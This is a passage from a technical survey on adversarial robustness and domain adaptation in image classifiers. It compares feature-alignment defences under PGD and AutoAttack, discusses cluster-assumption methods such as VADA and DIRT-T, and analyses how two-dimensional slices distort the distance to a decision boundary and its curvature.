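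If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the alignment is perfect. But class 1 is above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Every classifier's source and target error rates therefore add up to 1, so lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment forces some error whenever class proportions differ between the two domains. That result doesn't apply to these defences, because a perturbed image keeps its label and the proportions are therefore equal. Their counterexample also has equal proportions, so it shows that alignment can fail in this setting, but not that it always does.

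In ordinary domain adaptation, one can't check for this failure without target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that bringing the domains closer may introduce an unobservable error. The labels are available when training a defence against attacks, so one can freeze its feature extractor, train a new last layer on natural and perturbed features together, and add its errors on held-out images from the two domains. A large total would be a warning, although a better classifier might still reduce it.

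### What class-conditional alignment would guarantee

Class-conditional alignment has a simpler connection to accuracy that doesn't involve C. Suppose someone who knows each image's correct label guesses "natural" whenever the network classifies the image correctly and "perturbed" otherwise. This rule is right for every correctly classified natural image and every misclassified perturbed one. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

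½ (1 + clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

The network's prediction depends only on the features, so the best class-conditional discriminator must be at least this accurate. In the swap, the formula gives ½(1 + 0.977 − 0.023) = 97.7%, which equals the best discriminator's accuracy.

If even the best class-conditional discriminator does no better than chance, accuracy under attack must therefore equal clean accuracy. If the attack also finds an error whenever one exists within the budget, no correctly classified image can be within ε of the class boundary, so in this ideal case alignment guarantees a margin in input space. In practice, as with the bound, the guarantee covers only the attack that produced the perturbed features.

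### AFD under PGD and AutoAttack

Bashivan and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested them with PGD and AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The last column shows the formula above applied to the AutoAttack results.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack | Best class-conditional discriminator, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 94.89% | 0.55% | 0.0% | 0.6 | 97.4% |
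| Adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% | 3.9 | 74.9% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.30% | 43.48% | 9.8 | 69.2% |
| AFD, cross-entropy | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% | 9.9 | 76.2% |
| AFD, Wasserstein | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% | 22.1 | 74.3% |

AFD probably moved the class boundary. Its classification loss uses only natural images, and natural training alone gives 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The increase to 37.33% must therefore come from alignment, unless AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for some of the images that were still classified correctly.

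But there is little evidence that AFD moved the boundary farther than adversarial training did. Its lead under AutoAttack is 1.2 percentage points, and with 10,000 test images, sampling error alone could account for up to about 0.7 points. Most of the experiments were not repeated. Results for the same baseline also vary between papers by much more than 1.2 points. In *Robust Alignment*, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy was three points lower.

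Results on the other datasets were similar. Under AutoAttack, the Wasserstein version of AFD was 0.1 points ahead of adversarial training on MNIST, 0.3 behind on CIFAR-100 and level on Tiny ImageNet. TRADES was about three points ahead of AFD on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

### Why a large gap points to a weak attack

If the class boundary is more than ε away from an image, neither PGD nor AutoAttack can find an adversarial example within ε. The 22-point gap means that at least 22 in every 100 test images have an adversarial example within ε that PGD missed. The AutoAttack figure therefore replaces the PGD figure for judging the boundary.

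Croce and Hein report typical gaps between a defence's originally reported accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap is 3.0 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 3.4 points for TRADES. It is 24 points (from 60.6% to 36.64%) for a 2019 defence by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, which generates its training attacks by scattering features. AFD's gap is also close to 24 points.

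The individual attacks in AutoAttack give clues about the cause. One version of PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss. Another uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. AutoAttack's DLR attack targets nine wrong classes in turn. The feature-scattering network's accuracy was 64.42% under the cross-entropy attack and 37.29% under the DLR attack. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the accuracies were 44.75% and 44.28%.

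The gradient-free Square Attack also did better than the cross-entropy attack on the feature-scattering network, reducing its accuracy to 59.12%. An attack without gradients has less information, so it should normally do worse, as it did on the network of Mądry and colleagues. When it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Bashivan and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack result for AFD, so it is unclear whether the loss function, the step size or a folded boundary caused PGD to fail.

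AFD passes one common check for gradient masking, since attacks that used its own gradients were stronger than attacks transferred from a naturally trained network, which left 84.74% accuracy. But AutoAttack found many errors that PGD had missed, so passing this check doesn't rule out masking.

Part of the gap may come from the PGD settings, because 20 steps may have been too weak an attack on several of the networks, especially AFD. TRADES lost 9.8 points in Bashivan and colleagues' experiments but only 3.4 in Croce and Hein's, which used a larger network.

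The attack used in training can also widen the gap. Wang and colleagues developed a defence that separates robust features from non-robust and domain-specific ones. When they trained it with a DLR attack instead of PGD, accuracy under PGD rose from 57.97% to 63.28%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.64% to 48.30%. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have favoured the less robust network.

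### The case for AFD

Bashivan and colleagues' main evidence that AFD generalises comes from tests with attacks and perturbation budgets not used in training. For each attack, they plotted accuracy against the budget and computed the area under the curve, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The table gives these areas for the Wasserstein version of AFD on CIFAR-10. C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that works directly with differences between logits.

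| Attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | AFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| DeepFool | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| C&W | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| AutoAttack | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

AFD has a large lead under the first four attacks, which include attacks that use unfamiliar norms and a minimum-norm attack. Under AutoAttack, its area is between those of the other two methods.

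These areas are the closest thing to a margin measurement in the AFD paper. The area under a full robustness–perturbation curve equals the average distance to the boundary if misclassified images count as zero and distances are capped at the largest budget tested, which was 32/255 for both ℓ∞ PGD and AutoAttack. AFD's average distance would therefore be 17.9/255 under PGD and 7.7/255 under AutoAttack. Attacks can only overestimate distance, so the smaller value is closer to the truth. Under AutoAttack, the average distance would be 7.0/255 for adversarial training and 8.0/255 for TRADES.

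Even the AutoAttack values are rough, because Bashivan and colleagues tested only four budgets: 0, 8, 16 and 32/255. The naturally trained network's accuracy is 94.89% at zero and 0% at 8/255, so its area of 0.12 comes entirely from the straight line drawn between those two points. That area would mean an average distance of 3.8/255, but the true average could be far smaller. The same interpolation inflates the values for the defended networks, so testing more budgets could change the small differences between them.

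The shape of AFD's curve under PGD is also suspicious. Accuracy had already fallen to 59% at 8/255, and the area of 0.56 implies that it averaged around 50% between there and 32/255, so quadrupling the budget reduced accuracy only slightly. Under AutoAttack, accuracy at 16/255 was at most about 12%, if Bashivan and colleagues joined the tested budgets with straight lines. The PGD curve levels off while the stronger attack keeps succeeding, which suggests that PGD had stopped finding nearby errors.

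A second argument for AFD is that its discriminator's divergence estimates correlate with the loss of accuracy across attacks. But the formula above implies some correlation of this kind for any network, because the best class-conditional discriminator has to improve whenever an attack lowers accuracy. Training the same kind of discriminator on the frozen features of a naturally trained network, and on those of an adversarially trained one, would show how much of the correlation is specific to AFD.

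The third argument concerns the features. In an appendix to the AFD paper, 12 principal components explain 99% of the variance in AFD's features on CIFAR-10, compared with 70 for natural training and TRADES and 75 for adversarial training. The main text gives 9 for AFD. On CIFAR-100, the difference in the appendix is much smaller, with 304 components for AFD and 339 for TRADES, but the main text gives 76 for AFD.

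Fewer dimensions could help if they left an attacker fewer ways to change the features. But Bashivan and colleagues computed the components on natural test images, and perturbed images may have features outside the subspace those components span. They also found that PGD perturbations changed AFD's features less, relative to their length, than those of the other networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is more direct evidence, but repeating the measurement with AutoAttack's perturbations would show whether the features are stable or PGD failed to change them much.

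In the AutoAttack comparison, AFD's best result may be its clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, AFD nearly matched adversarial training's accuracy under attack (9.45% against 9.48%) and had higher clean accuracy (47.70% against 43.80%). On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher. This could mean that AFD's boundary is better placed among the natural images, even if it is no farther from them on average.

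### DIAL and ATDA

DIAL adds a pooled discriminator to adversarial training, so comparing it with adversarial training alone tests whether alignment moves the boundary farther. Levi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and a budget of 0.031.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
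| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| DIAL, KL version | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |
| DIAL, cross-entropy version | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| ATDA | 76.91% | 43.27% | 40.08% |

All five gaps between PGD and AutoAttack are under five points, so these results show no sign of the problem in AFD's evaluation. The KL version of DIAL leads TRADES by 0.67 points under AutoAttack. It also leads by 0.9 points on MNIST, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on SVHN. These consistent leads make a small real benefit plausible, especially since Levi and colleagues averaged three runs and found a standard deviation below 0.2 points.

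The comparison with TRADES may not isolate the discriminator's effect, though. The clean and AutoAttack figures for TRADES on CIFAR-10 are identical to those Croce and Hein measured on the published TRADES network. If Levi and colleagues used that network, other differences in training could account for the 0.67-point lead.

Levi and colleagues ran an ablation that removed the discriminator and compared accuracy under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was higher with the discriminator by 1.87 points in the KL version, 2.5 points in the cross-entropy version, and 0.83 points in a third version that also perturbs the network's weights during training. The main results list this last gain as 1.83 points but give the same change in clean accuracy, so one of the two figures may be a misprint. Under AutoAttack, the gain in the main results is 0.61 points. Levi and colleagues did not run the ablation with AutoAttack,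 so we can't tell from it whether the gains came from moving the boundary or partly from making PGD less effective.

The ablation helps explain why the cross-entropy version is less robust than adversarial training. Without the discriminator, its PGD accuracy would be about 51.8%, well below the 56.28% for adversarial training. The lower robustness therefore seems to come from the added loss on natural images, which also raises clean accuracy. The discriminator recovers part of the lost robustness.

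Levi and colleagues also report that the cross-entropy version has 80.51% accuracy under a 20-step ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 76.82% for adversarial training, although both networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Both figures are higher than the 72.91% accuracy of the most robust ℓ2-trained network that Croce and Hein tested under AutoAttack at that budget. The 20-step attack therefore probably missed many nearby boundary points, so its results are weak evidence of larger ℓ2 margins.

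ATDA, which matches means and covariances without a discriminator, was much less accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under attack. Its accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack differed by only 3.2 points, so its weaker robustness was visible with either attack. But on MNIST, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.31%, compared with 88.50% for adversarial training. Matching means and covariances may be enough on an easy dataset like MNIST but not on a harder one like CIFAR-10.

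### Few independent tests

There is no known independent re-evaluation of AFD. Wang and colleagues include AFD in their comparison, but their figures for it match the original paper's to the last digit, so they are copied and add no new evidence.

The RobustBench leaderboard accepts results from attacks designed for particular defences as well as from AutoAttack. AFD's 37.33% under AutoAttack is about half the highest figure in Bunzel's compilation of that leaderboard. An older copy of the leaderboard, reproduced in Carlini's *Initial Query*, lists 58.50% for a method that used a network similar in size to AFD's and trained on 100 million extra synthetic images. These comparisons show how much the field has progressed, but they provide little evidence about the effect of alignment, because data and architecture also differ.

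AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each one, even though the defences' own evaluations had included adaptive attacks. They concluded that this kind of test can't be fully automated. Boytsov (2025) describes a randomised ensemble of classifiers with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. A small gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is therefore reassuring only if both attacks work on the type of network being tested.

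Neither Bashivan and colleagues nor Levi and colleagues measured margins directly or reported the curvature of the class boundary. Their accuracy figures do not show whether the boundaries of aligned networks differ in shape from those of adversarially trained networks with similar robustness.

### A test that would settle the question

Bashivan and colleagues have published their code and pretrained models, so other researchers could measure AFD's margins without training anything. Separating the effect of alignment from other effects would take new training runs, for which DIAL is the better choice because a single setting controls the strength of its discriminator. A full test could proceed as follows:

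1. Train the KL version of DIAL with and without the discriminator's influence on the features, using the same architecture, training attack, schedule and random seeds. Train a third group in which the discriminator learns from shuffled domain labels. This keeps the extra network and its noisy gradients but removes the alignment. Use at least five seeds for each group.
2. Measure the distance from the same test images to each network's class boundary with several minimum-norm attacks in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and keep the shortest distance for each image. Include an attack that steers an image's features towards natural features of another class, since an attack on the usual loss may miss weaknesses that alignment leaves in the features.
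3. Search for further boundary points without gradients, for example by binary search between the test image and images of other classes. Use these points as additional starting points for the attacks.
4. Freeze each feature extractor and train new discriminators, both pooled and class-conditional, on the closest adversarial examples found in steps 2 and 3.
5. Measure curvature at the boundary points nearest to the images, using smooth activation functions or finite differences.

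Possible results, compared with the networks without alignment, would point to different explanations:

| Distance to the boundary | Discriminators on the closest examples | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Both less accurate | Alignment moved the boundary away |
| Larger, also with shuffled labels | About as accurate as before | The extra training signal helped in some other way |
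| Unchanged, but PGD accuracy is higher | About as accurate as before | PGD became less effective |
| Unchanged or smaller | Only the pooled one less accurate | Perturbed features moved into other classes |

The test needs enough images to detect a small effect. If an attack fools exactly one of the two networks on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy is 1 percentage point with 1,000 images and 0.3 with 10,000. DIAL's lead of 0.67 points would be too small to detect with 1,000 images and only about two standard errors with 10,000. Comparing the measured distances image by image would use more information than comparing robust accuracy at a single attack budget.

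## Aligning two datasets while keeping the class boundary out of dense data

Domain-adversarial training was originally used for domain adaptation, where the source images have labels but the target images don't. In the defences against attacks, the labels of perturbed images helped keep the classes apart. Without target labels, training can match the source and target features and still leave the class boundary running through a dense group of target images.

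### Matched features, divided clusters

Suppose each image is a single number. Target images of the first class are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and those of the second class between 9 and 11. Source images lie elsewhere, half in each class. The feature extractor maps each source image to −1 or 1 according to its class, and the last layer puts the boundary at 0. The target features then match the source features whenever half of the target images are mapped to −1 and the other half to 1, regardless of which images are in each half.

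| What the extractor does with the target clusters | Best discriminator | Target images with a feature between −1 and 1 | Target images within 0.1 of the boundary | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each cluster its own class's feature | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cuts each cluster in half | 50.5% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Swaps the clusters | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives both clusters the feature 1 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

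In the second row, the extractor's output switches from −1 to 1 over an interval 0.02 wide at the centre of each cluster. The class boundary therefore cuts through dense data in input space. In feature space it lies in an almost empty gap, so a plot of the features would wrongly suggest that the method had worked.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this. If the extractor can compute any function and no input occurs in both domains, the network can match the features perfectly, classify the source as well as possible and still get almost every target label wrong. Ben-David and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out, because it is useless whether or not we hold the features fixed. With fixed features, a class swap raises the joint error to 1, as in the two-feature example. If we instead count every network that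 matches the features as a candidate, the joint error can be zero, but two such networks can agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, so the divergence takes its maximum value of 2.

Real extractors are less flexible, and Shu and colleagues think that this limit, together with gradient-based training, explains why alignment often works. To test the effect of flexibility, they applied the discriminator at different depths of a network trained to transfer from MNIST to SVHN. With the discriminator six layers before the last, the estimated divergence was 0.486 (the maximum is 0.693) and target accuracy was 60.3%. Two layers later, where more of the network could be used to match the datasets, the divergence fell to 0.012 but target accuracy fell to 40.0%. Source accuracy was at least 97% in both cases. The divergence was estimated with logistic regression, which might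 have missed differences that a more flexible discriminator could detect.

### The cluster assumption

The cluster assumption is that inputs form clusters and that points in the same cluster belong to the same class. If it holds, the class boundary should run through regions with little data. This is useful for adaptation because one can find where the target data are dense without labels.

Virtual Adversarial Domain Adaptation (VADA), which Shu and colleagues introduced, adds two penalties based on this assumption to domain-adversarial training. The feature extractor and classifier minimise

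ℓ(source) − λ_d L_D + λ_s V(source) + λ_t [V(target) + E(target)]

Here ℓ is the classification loss, L_D is the discriminator's loss, and E is the average entropy of the predictions, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. With two classes, a prediction's entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 when one class has 99% probability. Minimising E therefore makes the network confident about target images and pushes the boundary away from them.

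Minimising entropy alone can't prevent the cut in the example, because 99% of the target images already get a confident prediction. The virtual adversarial loss, V, has the same form as the second term in TRADES, so it penalises changes in the prediction when the input is perturbed within a budget ε, and it needs no labels. With ε = 0.1, V is large for the 10% of target images near the cut. The network can lower V by moving the boundary into the gap between the clusters.

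The source loss can also hold the boundary in the wrong place, if the best classifier for the source is not the best one for the target. DIRT-T (Decision-boundary Iterative Refinement Training with a Teacher) therefore starts from a trained VADA network, drops the source images and the discriminator, and repeatedly minimises

λ_t [V(target) + E(target)] + β KL(previous predictions, new predictions)

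The last term keeps each round's predictions close to the previous round's. When Shu and colleagues removed it in a transfer from STL-10, another dataset of small photographs, to CIFAR-10, target accuracy began to fall immediately.

The table gives their target accuracies from 2018, which are now mainly of historical interest. DANN is the usual name for Ganin and Lempitsky's method. All images were normalised to remove differences in brightness and contrast within each colour channel.

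| Method | MNIST to SVHN | SVHN to MNIST | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 40.9% | 82.4% | 62.6% |
| DANN | 60.6% | 68.3% | 62.7% |
| VADA without V | 66.8% | 83.1% | 68.6% |
| VADA | 73.3% | 94.5% | 71.4% |
| DIRT-T | 76.5% | 99.4% | 73.3% |

In adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, accuracy was 14 points lower with alignment alone than with no adaptation, and 12 points higher with VADA. From STL-10 to CIFAR-10, the best value of the alignment weight λ_d was zero, so VADA's gain there came entirely from its penalties on the boundary. Shu and colleagues chose these settings using 1,000 labelled target images per task, so the results rely on some target labels.

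The penalties reduce the problem with flexible extractors but don't remove it. In the depth experiment, moving the discriminator two layers later lowered target accuracy from 70.4% to 61.5% for VADA and from 60.3% to 40.0% for DANN.

### Two boundaries that disagree

A domain discriminator has no information about where the class boundary is. Suppose 90% of target features are distributed exactly like source features and the other 10% lie in the gap between the classes. The best discriminator is then only 55% accurate, so the alignment looks nearly complete even though 10% of the target images are close to the boundary.

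*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* replaces the discriminator with a second label classifier. Both classifiers use the same features, and the discrepancy between them on an image is

d = (1/K) Σ |p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ|

where K is the number of classes and p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the two probabilities for class k. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the extractor and both classifiers to lower the classification loss on source images.
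2. Hold the extractor fixed and train the classifiers to lower the source loss minus the average of d on target images.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed and train the extractor to lower the average of d on target images, usually with several updates.

If the source features are at −1 and 1, for example, any threshold between them classifies the source perfectly. The second step pushes the two thresholds apart, to perhaps −0.9 and 0.9, so that the classifiers disagree about target features in between. The third step moves those features out of the gap. But a target feature at 1 gets the same prediction from both classifiers even if its image belongs to the other class, so the method can't correct a swap or most of a cut.

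The paper's main result is on VisDA, where the source is renderings of 3D models in 12 classes and the target is photographs. This result is also historical. The two-classifier method reached a mean accuracy over the classes of 71.9%, compared with 57.4% for DANN and 52.4% without adaptation. It improved every class, whereas DANN was worse than no adaptation on some, including plants (51.9% against 81.0%). The method's settings were chosen without target labels. Yang, Kim and Wang (2021), in *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that a boundary learned with only two classifiers may fit the new domain poorly, and extend the method to any number of them.

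### Smoothing the task loss or the discriminator's loss

VADA's virtual adversarial loss makes predictions smooth with respect to the input. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) studied smoothness with respect to the network's weights instead. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the largest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

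Smoothing different parts of the training loss had different effects when transferring from artworks to clip art in Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object. Target accuracy was 54.3% with no smoothing, 55.7% with a smoothed classification loss, 51.0% with a smoothed discriminator loss and 54.9% with both smoothed.

Rangwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the discriminator's role in measuring the divergence between domains. Smoothing its loss made it worse at telling the domains apart, so it underestimated the divergence and gave the extractor less useful gradients. Smoothing the classification loss seems to help by making training more stable. In a transfer from infographics to clip art, training without this smoothing became unstable as the curvature of the classification loss rose, and target accuracy dropped.

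Over all 12 transfers in Office-Home, smoothing only the classification loss raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 69.5% with a ResNet-50 and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer. In a comparison with other smoothing methods on four of these transfers, it raised average accuracy by 1.8 points. The comparison reports a gain of 2.4 points because it lists the baseline's average as 59.2%, but the baseline's four entries average 59.8%. Smoothing the whole loss gave an average of 59.7%, which is no improvement over the corrected baseline.

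Implementation details can matter more than these differences. Rangwani and colleagues report 80.6% on VisDA for their baseline, compared with 73.9% in the original publication of the same method. They attribute the difference to batch normalisation in the discriminator. Smoothing the classification loss then added 1.5 points.

None of these results show that the class boundary became flatter or moved away from the data. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same, so the class boundary doesn't change. But the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights does.

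In the preprint *Geometrically Regularized Transfer Learning with On-Manifold and Off-Manifold Perturbation*, Satou, Mitkiy and colleagues (2025) assume that realistic images lie near a thin, curved surface in input space, called the data manifold. Their method, MAADA, splits an adversarial perturbation into a part along this surface, which changes an image into another plausible one, and a part that leaves the surface. One penalty keeps predictions consistent along the surface, another smooths the boundary off the surface, and a third term aligns the source and target surfaces. A boundary that violates the cluster assumption by cutting through a cluster has to cross the surface, so perturbing images along the surface is a direct way to find it.

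The MAADA paper claims in its abstract that the method outperforms earlier ones on DomainNet, VisDA and Office-Home, but it has no experiments section and gives no usable numbers to support the claim. The preprint was withdrawn in November 2025 because the submitter had no right to agree to its licence, a reason unrelated to whether the idea works.

### Looking for the fault without target labels

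The depth experiment showed that low divergence and high source accuracy are poor evidence of a good boundary. Practitioners can run several other checks on unlabelled target images, but each can miss some problems.

The average entropy of a network's predictions on held-out target images shows whether the network is unsure about many of them. It can miss a boundary that cuts through dense data if the predictions change abruptly there, and it means little if training minimised it. In one transfer from MNIST to SVHN, Shu and colleagues found that entropy minimisation quickly led to a degenerate solution on the target. A network can reach zero entropy by assigning every target image to one class with full confidence. Comparing the predicted class proportions with the expected ones would expose that, but would not reveal that two classes had exchanged equal numbers of images.

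To find where the boundary cuts through dense target data, one can compare the margins of target images (their distances from the boundary) with those of source images in the same network. A small target margin alone doesn't indicate a cut, because ordinary networks have a boundary close to almost every image in adversarial directions. One can also test whether the predicted class changes on the line between a target image and each of its nearest target neighbours. Such changes are not always faults, since two classes that look alike, such as handwritten 4s and 9s, can share a cluster.

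Another check is to train two classifiers on the frozen features, make them disagree as much as possible on target images while they still fit the source, and measure the discrepancy. In *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, accuracy rose during training as the discrepancy fell. But both classifiers learn from the same source labels, so they can make the same error. The discrepancy also can't exceed 2/K for K classes, so its values aren't comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes.

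None of these checks can detect a clean swap. In the example, the correct network and the swapped one have the same value in every column of the table except accuracy. Comparing the adapted network's predictions with those of a network trained only on source images could reveal that whole clusters have changed class, but this helps only if the source-only network was mostly right about those clusters. A small labelled sample is more reliable. With 100 randomly chosen target images, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 5 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large swap or cut if nobody has used those images to tune the method.

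### Aligned networks under attack

A boundary that avoids dense target data can still be very close to each image in adversarial directions. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this using 20-step PGD with a small ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Transfer | DANN, clean | DANN, PGD | With adversarial training, clean | With adversarial training, PGD |
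|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to paintings | 89.0% | 5.5% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| Photographs to cartoons | 80.5% | 11.5% | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| Photographs to sketches | 74.2% | 24.0% | 78.0% | 75.3% |
| Cartoons to paintings | 84.8% | 0.5% | 76.2% | 55.0% |
| Cartoons to photographs | 92.3% | 1.0% | 93.1% | 80.2% |
| Cartoons to sketches | 78.0% | 25.8% | 80.1% | 77.2% |

Aligning two clean datasets therefore gave little robustness, even when measured with PGD, which can only overestimate robustness. Adversarial training made the networks much more robust, and in four of the six transfers it also raised clean accuracy.

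Fujii, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, had already found such a benefit for networks that locate objects in images. Adversarial training on source photographs raised mean average precision, a standard detection score, by up to 7.7 points on artistic images, and by up to 11.8 points when they added feature alignment. Adversarial training lowered the score when the domains differed only slightly, for instance in the weather. They could predict whether it would help or hurt from the Fréchet distance, which measures the difference between two distributions and needs no target labels. This distance describes the datasets and can't show where a trained network's boundary lies.

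Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, report much less success with adversarial training. When they attacked networks trained with five adaptation methods on four benchmarks, target accuracy fell sharply. Adversarial training on the target images recovered little of the lost accuracy and greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. The two papers used different datasets and adaptation methods, so the benefit of adversarial training probably depends on the task and how one combines it with adaptation.

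Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of target labels. Without them, adversarial training requires only that a network give a clean image and its perturbed copy the same prediction, which the network can do by changing its prediction for the clean image to match the wrong one for the copy. They therefore train an ordinary adapted network and freeze it, then train a second network against attacks, using the frozen network's predictions as a guide. This improved robustness while largely preserving clean accuracy. But the second network also learns the first one's mistakes, so if the frozen boundary cuts through a cluster or swaps two classes, robust training can reproduce the error and make it harder to correct.

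## Drawing a two-dimensional slice of the boundary

One way to look for a boundary that cuts through a cluster is to follow the predicted class along the line between two images. A two-dimensional slice does the same across a plane in input space, colouring each point by its predicted class. The colours are correct for that plane, but a CIFAR-10 image can also change in 3,070 other perpendicular directions, so two planes through the same image can give very different impressions of the same network.

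### How to draw a slice

1. Choose a centre x₀, usually a test image, and two directions d₁ and d₂.
2. Divide d₁ by its length to get u. Subtract from d₂ the part that lies along u, which leaves d₂ − (d₂·u)u, and divide the result by its length to get v.
3. Classify the image x₀ + au + bv for each pair (a, b) on a regular grid.
4. Colour each grid point by the predicted class and mark the position of x₀.
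5. Label both axes with ℓ2 length, on the same scale.
6. Shade every point where some pixel value is below 0 or above 1.

Since u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, distances in the picture match ℓ2 distances in input space as long as both axes use the same scale. Otherwise, a circle looks like an ellipse, and the picture distorts distances and curvature.

The grid can miss regions narrower than the spacing between its points. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, used 41 by 41 points with coordinates from −0.4 to 0.4. This takes 1,681 predictions and puts neighbouring points 0.02 apart.

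The valid images on a plane form a polygon, because each pixel value is limited by two straight lines, one where it reaches 0 and one where it reaches 1. If a value in x₀ is already 0 or 1, one of its lines passes through x₀. If the plane's directions are random and k values in x₀ are 0 or 1, the chance that the plane contains another valid image is k/2^(k−1), or about 1 in 26,000 for k = 20. An MNIST digit has hundreds of black pixels, so a random slice through one almost certainly contains no other valid image.

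Yue and colleagues clip invalid pixel values instead of shading the points that contain them. Clipping replaces a point on the plane with an image off the plane, so the axes no longer give true distances. A plane through three valid images is safer, because every point in the triangle between them is also valid.

### How far away a slice puts the boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the image, and let N be the unit vector perpendicular to it. The point with coordinates (a, b) is on the boundary when

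a(N·u) + b(N·v) = r

In the picture, this boundary is a straight line at distance r/c from the image, where c = √((N·u)² + (N·v)²) is the cosine of the angle between N and the plane. If the plane contains N, c is 1 and the picture shows the true distance. In any other plane, the boundary looks farther away than it is.

For a random plane, c is small. The squares of N's n coordinates add up to 1 in any set of perpendicular axes, so each averages 1/n, and c², the sum of two of them, averages 2/n. The boundary therefore typically appears in the slice at a distance of about r√(n/2), which is 39r for n = 3,072.

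Individual planes vary a lot around this value. The chance that c² exceeds t is (1 − t)^((n−2)/2), so in 90% of random planes the boundary appears at 23 to 173 times its true distance, with a median of 47.

A random plane can make a vulnerable network look safe. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 from an image, a normal distance for a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, and the picture covers points up to a distance of 1 from the image. Only about one random plane in five million would show the boundary, and the rest would show a single colour.

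Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove more generally that in a random subspace of m dimensions, the distance to a flat boundary is about r√(n/m) with high probability. The estimate also holds for a curved boundary if the curvature multiplied by r is at most 0.2m/n, or somewhat less for small m. (They define curvature by the largest ball that fits against either side of the boundary, at the point where that ball is smallest.) For a plane through a CIFAR-10 image, this limit is at most 0.00013, so even a gentle bend could void the guarantee if the boundary bends the same way in many directions. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless report accurate estimates for several trained networks.

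### Why a tilted slice exaggerates curvature

When a plane contains the perpendicular to a surface at a point, the curve where it cuts the surface has the surface's own curvature in that direction. By Meusnier's theorem, tilting the plane by an angle φ away from the perpendicular, while keeping the same tangent direction, multiplies the curve's curvature by 1/cos φ. On a globe, the plane of the equator contains the perpendicular to the surface, while the plane of the 60th parallel is tilted 60° away from it, so the 60th parallel has half the equator's radius and twice its curvature.

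In a slice, cos φ equals the earlier c as long as the boundary's perpendicular hardly changes direction across the picture. In a typical random plane, the distance and the curvature then both appear 39 times too large. Their product, which describes the boundary's shape regardless of scale, is n/2 = 1,536 times too large.

But a random plane can also miss the direction in which the boundary bends most. The boundary has n − 1 perpendicular tangent directions at each point, and a slice through that point contains only one tangent direction. The curvature in that direction is a weighted average of the principal curvatures, where each weight is the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the corresponding principal direction. For a random tangent direction, the weights are equal on average, so the expected curvature is the mean of the principal curvatures.

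In the earlier example, the boundary has one principal curvature of 10 and 3,070 of zero. A slice containing the perpendicular and a random direction would typically show this boundary as straight. If the first principal direction replaces the random one, the slice would show an arc with a radius of 0.1.

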